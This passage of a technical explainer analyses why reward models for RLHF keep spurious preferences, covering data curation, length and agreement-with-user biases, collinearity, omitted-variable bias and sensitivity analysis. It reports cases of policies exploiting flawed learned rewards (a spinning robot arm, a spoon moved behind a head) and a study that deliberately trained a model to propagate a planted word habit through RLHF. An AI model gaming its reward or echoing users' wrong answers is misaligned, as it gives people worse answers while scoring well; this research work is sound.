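| Overall preferences of crowd workers, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Soon levelled off or rose at every model size |

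The test labels may partly explain the lack of progress on overall preferences. The crowd workers and GPT-4 were sensitive to style, and the reward models became less so as they trained, so they disagreed with those labels more often. Adjusting for length and formatting revealed an advantage for the 72B model over the 7B model on most of these tests, but more data still did not help. Wang and colleagues do not determine why.

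The results on length differ from the plateau in the simulation, probably because a large language model can learn to recognize a good short answer from its text, whereas the simulated noise permanently hid part of each answer's quality. The source of the data also mattered. After training on 800,000 pairs from a single site, a 7B model scored 84.4 on the benchmark RewardBench with Stack Exchange data, 77.0 with Reddit data and 69.0 with Quora data.

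*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the effects of quantity and curation. The team pooled preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. People checked some of the labels with search engines and other tools, and language models used these checked examples as a guide to label more pairs. The team also looked for new pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the small starting dataset. Adding curated pairs kept raising the average benchmark score, and about 290,000 of them were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

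The quality of the checking made a large difference. In one round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, while human curation added 2.3. In a separate comparison, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, and people who followed the full procedure with tools raised it by 3.2. The team also gained from the pairs they had discarded by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, because the texts were usable but many of the labels were wrong. Curation changes the population optimum that the model approaches, whereas more uncurated data from a flawed source bring the model closer to the existing optimum.

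Curation also reduced the influence of style. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the team's earlier 8B model was right on 49.3% of pairs and the new one on 86.5%. But a 0.6B model trained on the same 26 million curated pairs scored only 54.8%, so the base model limited how much the data helped.

### Biases in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for bias, including three of these curated models. The other two were a strong 8B model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one based on DeBERTa. Most of the tests were contrastive, changing one feature of a question or answer whose correctness was known.

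| Bias | How the researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Compared a wrong maths answer (184 words on average) with a correct one of 171 words, then with a wordier correct one of 477 | Length affected accuracy in all five; the DeBERTa model favoured the wordier answer, while several newer ones penalized it |
| Hedging | Put "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
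| Position | Moved the correct option in a list | Deviations of 2% to 28% between positions |
| Agreement with the user | Had the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise got right | The models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases |
| Writing style of particular language models | Correlated reward with how typical a text was of one language model compared with others | Average correlation about 0.1 in absolute size; 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models |

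Developers had trained the newer models on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, and several of these models preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. A shifted test set in which the correct answer is always shorter would miss this fault, because favoring short answers raises accuracy on that set. The set should also include pairs in which the correct answer is longer, and the developer should report accuracy separately for each kind of pair.

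The three Skywork models had the same training pipeline but different base models. The 0.6B model preferred the user's wrong answer 43% of the time, and the two 8B models did so 24% and 31% of the time. A better base model therefore seems to reduce this fault without new comparisons, but not to remove it. Fein and colleagues tested finished models, so their results show that biases remain after training on 26 million curated pairs, but not whether those biases were still shrinking.

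### What a flat curve leaves open

A flat curve can't show why the fault persists. The length weight of 0.5 in the earlier example could come from raters who like length itself, or from an omitted quality that increases with length, such as useful detail. Either cause would produce almost the same accuracy curves on both test sets, but new instructions to raters might correct the first and not the second. A flat curve can also result from features that never vary separately or a training procedure that restricts the weights. Even if the reward model is sound, a shifted test set with biased labels can produce one.

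The curve is also informative only over the range of sample sizes that the developer tried. While training the 72B model, Wang and colleagues saw the training loss drop suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. An experiment that stopped at 128,000 pairs would have missed this drop. If accuracy on the shifted set hasn't moved over several doublings of the data, the developer has good reason to stop buying the same kind of comparisons, but still has to find out which cause is responsible.

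## Checking that causal and spurious features vary separately

A reward model cannot learn separate weights for two features that always change together. This is a good cause to check first if accuracy on the shifted test set has stopped rising, because the developer only has to measure the features in existing comparison pairs.

### The rank condition

Write Δ for the feature difference in a pair, as a column of numbers. In a linear reward, what the data reveal about the weights depends on the average of these differences multiplied by each other:

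S = average of ΔΔᵀ over all pairs.

Each diagonal entry of this difference matrix is the average square of one feature's difference, and each other entry is the average product of two features' differences. For any direction v in which the weights could move, vᵀSv is the average of (v·Δ)². If that average is zero, v·Δ is zero in every pair, and moving the weights along v changes no prediction:

(w + t·v)·Δ = w·Δ + t·(v·Δ) = w·Δ for every t.

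Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, prove that Bradley-Terry weights are identified exactly when no such direction exists. This is equivalent to the smallest eigenvalue of S, which is the variation along its least varied direction, being above zero. In the earlier example where the correct answer is always 100 words longer, S has eigenvalues of 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1).

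When the condition fails, a developer can still obtain a unique set of weights by removing the part that lies in the zero directions. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) shows that this leaves every choice probability in the data unchanged. But the resulting weights are only a convention and can differ from the raters' own. If raters care only about accuracy, with weights of (2, 0) on accuracy and length, the method gives (1, 1), which puts weight on length even though the raters put none.

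The condition does not require a chain of comparisons linking all the answers, because the same weights apply to every answer. In an example from Li and Xu, adapted here to accuracy and length, raters compare a short wrong answer with a long correct one, and a short correct answer with a long wrong one. No comparison links the first pair to the second, yet the feature differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) determine both weights.

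### How a policy exploits a free direction

A policy can produce answers that differ in ways that never occur in the data. Padding an answer with 100 words changes its features by (0, 1), which is not a multiple of (1, 1). If the fitted weights have moved from (2, 0) to (1, 1), the padding raises the score by 1 without improving quality, and the policy learns to pad.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that maximum likelihood converges, but they measure the error in the weights using a norm weighted by S. Their guarantee therefore covers reward differences on pairs like those in the data. Along a direction with no variation, the weighted error is zero however wrong the weights are. They also construct a problem with four possible answers in which the policy that picks the highest-scoring answer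 loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, at every sample size. A more cautious method judges each policy by the lowest average reward consistent with the data, and its loss falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues think the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model serves a similar purpose.

A free direction is harmless if the policy's answers cannot vary along it either. Word count and character count are almost perfectly correlated both in any dataset and in the policy's answers, so it hardly matters how the reward model divides the weight between them. The division does matter for length and accuracy, because a policy can easily write a long wrong answer.

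### The price of near collinearity

Exact collinearity is rare in real text, and anything short of it leaves the weights identified. The cost is a larger sample. Suppose the differences of two features have correlation r and are scaled to have an average square of 1. Then

S = [1, r; r, 1], with eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r,

and inverting S shows that the variance of each weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. Econometricians call this the variance inflation factor.

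In the earlier example where raters care only about accuracy, the length weight had a standard error of about 0.05 after 4,000 comparisons in which accuracy and length varied separately. The table shows how the standard error rises when the two are correlated.

| Correlation r | Pairs in which the longer answer is correct | Variance multiplied by | Standard error with 4,000 comparisons | Comparisons needed for about 0.05 |
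|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.05 | 4,000 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5.3 | 0.11 | 21,000 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 50 | 0.35 | 200,000 |
| 0.999 | 99.95% | 500 | 1.09 | 2,000,000 |
| 1 | 100% | No limit | None | No number is enough |

At a correlation of 0.99, only about 20 of the 4,000 pairs have a shorter correct answer, and nearly all the information about the separate weights comes from those 20. Another 20 pairs like them would improve the estimate of the length weight as much as another 4,000 from the original source, so it makes sense to build such pairs deliberately.

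Small samples can also make near collinearity look exact. At the same correlation, a sample of 100 comparisons has a 61% chance of containing no exceptions. Its smallest eigenvalue is then zero, even though more comparisons from the same source would eventually include some. Even a positive smallest eigenvalue doesn't guarantee a usable fit. Li and Xu point out that if some set of weights predicts every recorded choice correctly, the likelihood keeps rising as those weights grow, so no finite best fit exists. Penalizing large weights produces a finite fit, but the size of the fitted weights then depends largely on the strength of the penalty.

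### Flexible models and the support

The rank condition relies on the reward being linear. Suppose raters compare long correct answers with short wrong ones, and long correct answers with short correct ones. The differences in correctness and length are (1, 1) and (0, 1), so a linear model can learn both weights. Its score for a long wrong answer, which never appeared in the comparisons, then relies on the assumption that extra length has the same effect on wrong answers as on correct ones.

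A neural network need not make that assumption. It could learn to reward length only in wrong answers and still fit the comparisons. For a flexible model, comparisons identify reward differences only on the support. Outside the support, the scores depend on how the network generalizes, which depends on its architecture, pretraining and how the developer trains it.

Causal inference has a corresponding requirement, called overlap or positivity. To estimate a drug's effect on older patients from hospital records, a researcher needs some older patients who took it and some who didn't. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this to comparisons by treating the prompt and two answers as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. It requires every combination of underlying feature values to have some chance of appearing, because positivity cannot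 hold for the texts themselves when a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of possible answers. The paper's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. As in the linear example above, a stronger assumption about the reward can make up for some of the missing combinations.

Their first experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, and selected training sets with different correlations between the two scores. The reward model was trained only on the texts and the resulting preferences.

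| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The gap is already 4.8 points with no correlation in training, probably because a negative correlation makes the two qualities offset each other, so the answers are closer in reward. The gap roughly doubles as the training correlation rises to 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, well within the range where accuracy drops. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical problem that unlimited data could solve, not a failure of identification. The loss at 0.6 is still notable because the variance inflation factor there is only 1.6. A network that has to find both features in the text seems to lose more accuracy from their correlation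 than a linear model that receives them directly.

A second experiment removed the overlap completely. In the HH-RLHF dataset, people judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The researchers used synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of answers to provocative prompts. When each prompt type appeared in training with only one of the two goals, all three architectures they tested scored below 55% on the missing combinations. Accuracy rose as they added those combinations to the training data. An architecture designed to ignore the prompt type helped most when prompt type and goal were strongly but not perfectly matched.

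### Early experiments with simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that test accuracy reveals little about such faults. They trained reward models for three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm's fingertip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated the preferences from a known reward function, so they could measure how well each resulting policy actually performed.

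The model received both causal features, which determined the true reward, and features that did not, which the paper calls distractors. In Reacher, the causal features were the fingertip's position relative to the target and the force at the joints. The distractors were the angles and speeds of the joints and the coordinates of the target. The researchers produced behaviour of varying quality by replacing between 0% and 100% of a skilled policy's actions with random ones. The table gives results for 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, in that order.

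| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9%, 96.2%, 96.6% | 4%, 5%, 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89.1%, 96.0%, 97.6% | 6%, 44%, 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 86.9%, 91.8%, 92.8% | 0%, 0.3%, 1.3% | 97% |

With the largest dataset, each learned reward gave the poor policy trained on it a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward, so a failure to optimize the learned reward cannot explain the results.

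In Reacher, the arm learned to fold up and spin. Joint speed had a slight positive correlation with true reward in the training data, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The policy raised the speed far beyond anything in the data, which turned a small error in the weight into a large error in reward. Removing the distractors improved the policy drastically and raised test accuracy slightly. The gain in accuracy suggests that the data contained some evidence against the distractors and that the collinearity was not exact.

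The feeding task failed because of a gap in the support. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon in one direction always brought it closer. The reward model learned to favour that direction, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The spoon's position relative to the mouth is a causal feature, so removing distractors did not help.

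More data helped unevenly. Success at feeding rose from 6% to 60%, a large gain, although Tien and colleagues emphasize the remaining failure. In Reacher, success rose slightly, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7, compared with −5.6 for the policy trained on the true reward. The number of recordings also grew much less than the number of comparisons. The researchers compared every possible pair among 40, 120 or 324 recordings, all made in the same way, so eight times as many recordings produced 67 times as many comparisons.

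In a fourth task, where a simulated animal runs forward, more data did correct the learned reward. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it well above the better policy, but with 52,326 it ranked them correctly. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on one feature, forward speed, which the reward model received directly.

The researchers also tried collecting new data from the policy. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons involving 10 recordings of the latest policy and briefly retrained the reward model, but the policies still performed poorly. A penalty for leaving the training data, based on a classifier trained beforehand, made performance worse because the policy learned to exploit the classifier too. In the itch task, neither more data nor removing distractors was enough. Performance improved greatly only when the model received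 a feature recording whether a scratch had occurred, so a failure to combine features can look like collinearity.

### When the trained model writes the answers

Drawing both answers from the model being trained keeps the comparisons close to what it produces, but also limits them to the combinations of features it tends to produce. If its careful answers tend to be long, formal and full of headings, and its careless ones short and plain, then care, length, formality and formatting vary together. Some developers sample several answers and keep only the best and worst, which widens the difference in quality and tends to strengthen the correlation between quality and the features that accompany it.

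Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee tested an extreme case in *Alignment Tampering* (ICML 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" often or a bad answer that did not. They then used the model in ordinary RLHF. It wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst.

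In 41.21% of the pairs only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.12%, or about six pairs, only the rejected answer did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, at 36.05% and 1.31%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the version without it in 79.4% of pairs with otherwise similar content. Yet the reward model trained on its choices scored the version with the word higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Training the original model further with either this reward model or DPO raised the share of its answers containing the word from 19.4% to 100%.

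The collinearity was not exact, because in more than half the pairs the word appeared in both answers or in neither, so quality varied while the word did not. A linear model with a direct measure of quality could have learned the weight on quality from those pairs, and then learned a weight of zero on the word. The reward model had to infer quality from the text, and the word was probably easier to learn.

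Several variations help locate the cause. When answers with the word were only slightly better, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the word's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were no better, its frequency did not rise. In another test, pairs in which only the preferred answer contained the word made up just 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset, and this produced about as much amplification as the original dataset. Presumably few of the other pairs had the word in only one answer, so the 5% supplied most of the evidence about it.

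Part of the effect arose because this model's answers with the word really were better than those without it. Four independent reward models that preferred answers without the word still increased its frequency when they selected among this model's answers. Training two ordinary language models with the faulty reward model raised the word's frequency from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. A developer who sees a habit spreading during training should therefore test the reward model on pairs of answers with similar content before concluding that it is the cause.

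Three reward models designed to resist such faults either failed to stop the word from spreading or slowed both its spread and the improvement in quality. Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy also slowed both by the fifth round. By then, most of the added pairs contained the word in both answers, so they gave information about quality but no direct information about the word. Hahm and colleagues conclude that a remedy probably has to separate quality from the unwanted behaviour during data generation, labelling or optimization. They built the correlation deliberately, and it is still unknown whether one this strong arises in ordinary training.

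### Running the check

The developer starts by listing the features that should matter, such as correctness and completeness, and those that shouldn't, such as length, headings, hedging and agreement with the user. For each pair of answers, the developer records the difference in every feature, then scales each feature's differences to have an average square of 1 and computes S. The developer should not subtract the average differences first, as the usual correlation formula does. If the developer always subtracts the wrong answer from the correct one, the difference in correctness is always 1, so subtracting the average leaves only zeros and the correlation is undefined. Randomizing which answer comes first avoids this problem.

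Pairwise correlations can miss a dependence among three features. Suppose all differences in length come from explanations and caveats, which vary independently and by equal amounts. Length has a correlation of only 0.71 with each, but it equals their sum, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero. A policy could break this pattern by repeating itself, which adds length without adding explanations or caveats. The eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue shows which features are involved, and the diagonal of the inverse of S gives each weight's variance inflation factor. The developer should repeat the calculation for each type of task, because a feature's value can depend on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which matters more in a summary than in creative writing.

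How small an eigenvalue is acceptable depends on what the policy will do. The developer can sample answers from a partly trained policy, or take the highest-scoring of many samples, and compute their feature differences from ordinary answers. The standard error of the predicted reward for such a difference d is approximately

√(dᵀS⁻¹d / (n·k)),

where n is the number of comparisons and k is the average of p(1 − p), with p the predicted chance of each choice. In the example with 4,000 comparisons and a correlation of 0.99, the standard error is 0.05 for a long correct answer against a short wrong one. For 600 words of padding it is 2.1, more than the true value of being correct.

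Measurement errors can make features seem to vary separately when they don't. Suppose two features are perfectly correlated, but a language model scores each with independent errors that make up 20% of the variance in its scores. The measured correlation is then 0.8, which gives a variance inflation factor of 2.8, when the true value is infinite. Checking a sample of pairs by hand, especially those that seem to break the correlation, shows whether the features really differ or the model scored them wrongly.

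The check covers only the features on the list, which is its most serious limitation. A developer could instead compute S from the reward model's internal representation. But if that representation has 4,096 coordinates, S has a zero eigenvalue whenever there are fewer than 4,096 comparisons, and usually has many tiny eigenvalues even when there are more. The representation's directions also have no names, and training the whole network changes them. The same standard error can still flag policy answers that differ from ordinary ones in poorly covered directions, and people can read those answers to look for unlisted features, but this will not reveal a feature that the representation doesn't record.

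## Checking for qualities the model does not observe

Even when a reward model's features vary separately, length can receive an unwanted weight if the model omits a quality that drives the raters' choices and tends to increase with length. The weight on length then absorbs part of that quality's effect. This weight is unique, so training with other seeds reproduces it, and more comparisons from the same source only make the estimate more precise.

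### What the weight on length absorbs

The effect is easiest to derive in linear regression, where the formula is exact. Suppose an outcome y depends on the difference in length, L, and the difference in accuracy, A:

y = w_L·L + w_A·A + noise.

The accuracy difference can be split into a part that length predicts and a remainder v that is uncorrelated with length:

A = d·L + v, where d = average(A·L) / average(L²).

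Substituting this into the equation for y gives

y = (w_L + w_A·d)·L + (w_A·v + noise).

A regression on length alone therefore estimates w_L + w_A·d, where w_A is the weight on accuracy, the omitted feature, and d is the slope from regressing accuracy on length. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls the extra term, w_A·d, omitted variable bias. It is zero if raters don't care about accuracy or if accuracy and length are uncorrelated.

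### What changes in a logistic model

In a Bradley-Terry model, the remainder w_A·v joins the randomness in the raters' choices. Logistic regression assumes that this randomness has a fixed size, so it accounts for the extra amount by shrinking the weights. The weight on length becomes approximately

(w_L + w_A·d) / √(1 + 0.346·w_A²·var(v)).

The constant 0.346 comes from replacing the logistic curve with a normal curve of similar shape. Mood (2009), in *Logistic Regression*, derives almost the same formula with 1/3.29, or 0.304, instead of 0.346.

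The weights on the observed features shrink even when the omitted feature is uncorrelated with them. Suppose accuracy and completeness each add 2 to an answer's reward, and in every pair exactly one answer is accurate and exactly one is complete. In half the pairs, one answer has both qualities and wins 98% of comparisons. In the rest, each answer has one quality and wins 50%. The accurate answer wins 74% overall, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.05, so a model that does not observe completeness gives accuracy a weight of 1.05 instead of 2.

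Mood simulated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 observations with two uncorrelated features, then fitted a model that omitted one. The remaining feature had a true weight of 1. Its average estimate was 0.95 when the omitted feature's weight was 0.5, 0.84 when it was 1, and 0.61 when it was 2. Random assignment doesn't prevent this underestimate, as *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) explains for medical trials.

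Pure shrinkage does little harm when a developer only needs to rank answers. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, points out that it preserves the ratios of the remaining weights and the ranking of cases. In Cramer's simulations, omitting an uncorrelated feature reduced a remaining feature's weight from 1.00 to 0.66 but left that feature's average effect on the choice probability at 0.129. Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, considers the shrinkage desirable because a predicted probability should reflect how much information the model has.

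The scale of the reward does, however, affect a policy trained with a fixed penalty. Kallus's unknown choice curve can account for the shrinkage only if the shrinkage is equally strong for every prompt, which fails if raters rely on unobserved qualities more in some subjects than in others. A developer who adds a feature to the model should compare the ratios of the weights before and after, because all the weights may grow even if the new feature is uncorrelated with the old ones.

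### An example with accuracy left out

Suppose the differences in accuracy and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Raters' choices follow 2 times the accuracy difference, so the true weights are 2 on accuracy and 0 on length. A model with both features learns these weights.

If the model has only length, the slope d is 0.6 and the remainder has a variance of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The weight on length becomes

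(2 × 0.6) / √(1 + 0.346 × 4 × 0.64) = 1.2 / √(1 + 0.346 × 2.56) ≈ 0.87.

Solving for the population optimum numerically, with normally distributed differences, gives 0.84, so the approximation is slightly high. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the standard error from about 0.08 to about 0.008, but the estimate still settles near the same wrong value.

The weight on length predicts these data well. An answer one unit longer than its rival wins about 70% of the time, because it is usually more accurate. The weight becomes a problem when it is used to train a policy, which can add length without adding accuracy. With the penalty τ at 0.5, one unit of padding makes an answer about 5.7 times as likely as it should be.

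### Does a language model omit anything?

In practice, a reward model is a language model that receives the full text of both answers rather than a short list of features, so its inputs already include accuracy, completeness and everything else in the text. Nobody has to list every relevant quality in advance, but a quality can still fail to affect the score.

Raters' choices depend partly on information that isn't in the text. A rater may run two programs and prefer the one that works, or look up a citation and find that it doesn't exist. The reward model receives only the text, not the result of the check or the rater's aims, such as whether they want a quick answer or a lesson.

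In other cases the information is in the text, but the model fails to extract it. A small network can miss a false step in a proof that a mathematician would find. Larger models and more data can help here, as they probably did with short answers on Stack Exchange.

A model can also measure a quality with error. For instance, it may infer accuracy from precise wording and plausible detail, which usually but not always accompany accurate answers. Biørn (2017), in *Identification, Instruments, Omitted Variables, and Rudimentary Models*, asks where the borderline lies between omitted variables and latent variables that a model represents by proxies or error-prone measurements. The same calculation for the weight on length applies to both.

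Suppose the model has length and a noisy measure of accuracy, M = A + e, where the error e is unrelated to accuracy and length. If s² is the variance of the error, the best linear prediction of accuracy in the example is

A ≈ [0.64 / (0.64 + s²)]·M + [0.6·s² / (0.64 + s²)]·L.

The slope on length is positive whenever the measure has any error, because length helps correct for it. Multiplying both slopes by 2 and applying the logistic shrinkage gives the weights in the table.

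| Share of the measure's variance that is true accuracy | Weight on the measure | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.60 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 1.29 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| No measure of accuracy | None | 0.87 |

A test result that cannot be inferred at all from the text belongs in the bottom row, and a quality that the model partly extracts from the text belongs somewhere in the middle. In each case, length gets a weight of zero only if it does not help predict accuracy once the model's other information is taken into account. The same mechanism explains at least part of the plateau in the simulation by Moya and colleagues.

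But the three causes have different remedies. A stronger base model may extract more from the text, while an outside check requires someone to record its result. Removing length's contribution to the scores would stop the policy from padding, but it would also discard the evidence length gives about accuracy. If the raters cannot tell which answer is accurate, recording more of what they know won't help.

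A developer who suspects that a reward model misses a particular quality can measure that quality on a few thousand held-out pairs, for example by running the code in each answer. The developer can then fit a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choices from the difference in the reward model's score and the difference in the measured quality. If the quality still predicts the choices, the reward model has missed at least part of it. In the example with accuracy left out, this regression would give accuracy a weight of 2 and the reward model's score a weight of 0. Errors in the new measurement would make the omission look smaller than it is.

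### When users' aims affect both prompts and choices

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which choice frequencies identify how a change in an answer would affect preferences. Besides the overlap between features discussed earlier, they assume:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one that the person would make if shown that prompt and those answers.
- Unconfoundedness: the prompt and answers that a person sees are independent of how that person would choose.
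- Latent sufficiency: a set of underlying features captures everything in the texts that affects the reward.

Unconfoundedness is doubtful when people write their own prompts, because what they want from an answer affects both what they ask and which answer they choose. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics and also like detailed answers full of jargon. Suppose jargon adds 1 to the reward for experts and subtracts 1 for everyone else, and experts write 90% of the prompts on some topic. The answer with jargon is then chosen 68% of the time. A reward model trained without data on who is asking gives jargon a weight of about 0.78 on that topic, so a patient who asks about it gets the answer that experts prefer.

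Here the topic is a proxy for the rater's expertise, much as length was for accuracy. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the link between topic and expertise, although the two groups would still disagree. Recording each rater's expertise also helps, but only if some patients have rated answers on that topic. Collecting more choices of the same kind may not help. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simple model of repeated choice, some biased users act exactly like unbiased users in a different environment.

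Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also write that failing to measure any factor that affects rewards necessarily leads to omitted variable bias. If this means that a spurious feature must gain weight, it is too strong for the linear reward used here. An omitted quality that is uncorrelated with the measured features shrinks their weights but doesn't give a spurious feature any weight.

Their experiment on UltraFeedback can be read as a case of imperfect extraction, because the reward model had to infer truthfulness and instruction following from fixed representations of the texts. They attribute the loss of accuracy at high correlations to the small number of training pairs in which the two qualities conflicted. But if the differences were normally distributed, about 14% of the 15,000 training pairs, or roughly 2,000, would conflict at a correlation of 0.9. That should be plenty to estimate two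 weights on accurately measured features, so errors in the inferred qualities probably contributed. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because every training set was the same size.

The experiment on HH-RLHF deals with users' aims directly. The researchers built training sets of 30,000 comparisons and varied the share in which the type of prompt (ordinary or provocative) matched the rater's goal (helpfulness or harmlessness). They tested three designs:

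- The base model received the goal as an additional input.
- The two-headed model computed one shared representation of the text, then used a separate output for each goal.
- The adversarial model added a second network that tried to predict the goal from the shared representation, and training penalized the representation for making this possible.

The table shows accuracy on new pairs whose prompt type did not match the goal, with the base model's accuracy on matching pairs for comparison.

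| Matching pairs in training | Base, mismatched | Two-headed, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% |

The adversarial design scored 4.6 points higher than the base model when 80% of the training pairs matched, but 1.4 points lower when all of them matched. Changing the architecture therefore helped the model use the mismatched pairs it had, but couldn't make up for having none. The base model's accuracy rose on matching pairs as it fell on mismatched ones, so an ordinary test set would have made the more confounded data look better.

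All three models were given the rater's goal, which a company usually doesn't record. The experiment therefore shows how much can go wrong even when the confounding goal is observed, and the paper acknowledges that unobserved goals remain a problem. It suggests asking raters to explain their choices or inferring their goals from other information about them. Either method would give the model at best a noisy measure of the goal, so some of the bias would probably remain.

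### How strong would an omitted quality have to be?

A developer can rarely measure every quality that might be missing. With sensitivity analysis, the developer can calculate how strong an omitted quality would have to be to account for an estimated weight, then judge whether such a quality is plausible. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure this strength in linear regression with two shares of variance. The first is the share of the included feature's remaining variance that the omitted quality explains, after accounting for the other features in the regression. The second is the share of the outcome's remaining variance that the omitted quality explains, after accounting for both the other features and the included feature.

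Their robustness value is the size that both shares would need to reach to reduce the estimate to zero:

RV = ½·(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom)

and t is the estimate divided by its standard error. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate it with a study of attitudes towards peace in Darfur, which found that people injured in attacks were more in favour of peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. Gender, which strongly affected how attackers treated people, gave a benchmark of 1% for injury and 12% for attitudes. An omitted factor no stronger than gender therefore couldn't explain the whole result.

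In the length example, a developer could code each choice as 1 or 0 and run a linear regression on the length difference. The coefficient is 0.18 and f is 0.39, so the robustness value is 32%. The omitted quality, accuracy, explains 36% of the variance in length and 27% of the remaining variance in the choices. Although only the first share is above 32%, together they are exactly enough to reduce the coefficient to zero.

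With 1,000 comparisons, t is about 12, and with 100,000 it is about 123, but the robustness value is 32% in both cases. Cinelli and Hazlett describe robustness to confounding as "an identification problem, impervious to sample size considerations". So a highly significant length weight is not evidence that raters care about length itself.

It is hard to judge how strong an omitted quality could plausibly be. A natural benchmark is a quality that the developer has measured, such as completeness, but the omission may distort that quality's estimated effect too. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a feature with no effect and an omitted factor exactly as strong as a measured one. An informal comparison suggested that the omitted factor would reduce the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.31, whereas their corrected bound gave the right answer of 0. They also warn that weak benchmarks make a result look more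 robust than it is, and they decline to set a general threshold for an acceptable robustness value. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that the data can't refute even the assumption that the bias is zero, so the data can't settle what is plausible.

### From linear regression to reward weights

Cinelli and Hazlett leave non-linear models to future research. One workaround is to fit a linear regression to a yes-or-no outcome, as above. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) does this for whether hospital patients were alive after 30 days, and finds a robustness value of 4.2% for the effect of a heart procedure.

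The linear formula gives only a rough guide to a logistic weight, because it includes the bias from correlation but not the shrinkage. Adding an omitted quality to a logistic model removes both, so the weight on length can rise even as the bias falls. The formula is more useful for checking whether an omitted quality could explain the whole weight than whether it could explain half, because shrinkage alone doesn't reduce a non-zero weight to zero.

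For a reward model, a developer can also work backwards from the logistic formula. If the true weight on length is zero and the omitted quality has a variance of 1, that quality would need the weight shown in the table to produce the observed length weight of 0.87.

| Correlation between length and the omitted quality | Weight the omitted quality would need | Choices won by an answer one unit better in that quality, all else equal |
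|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 98% |
| Below about 0.46 | No weight is enough | None |

The linear method puts the limit for the correlation at about 0.36, rather than 0.46, because it allows the omitted quality to explain all the remaining variation in the choices. A normally distributed quality that acts through the logistic curve cannot explain all of it. The limit of 0.46 depends on that assumed distribution, so a correlation between 0.36 and 0.46 is inconclusive.

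Above 0.46, the developer has to judge the correlation and the weight together. If length could plausibly have a correlation of 0.8 with useful detail, a weight of only 1.2 on useful detail would account for the whole length weight. In that case, telling raters to ignore length would not remove that weight.

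## Checking whether training itself keeps a spurious weight

A spurious weight can persist even when the features vary separately and the reward model's inputs include every quality that drives the raters' choices. In that case, the training procedure causes the weight, and the developer may be able to remove it without new data.

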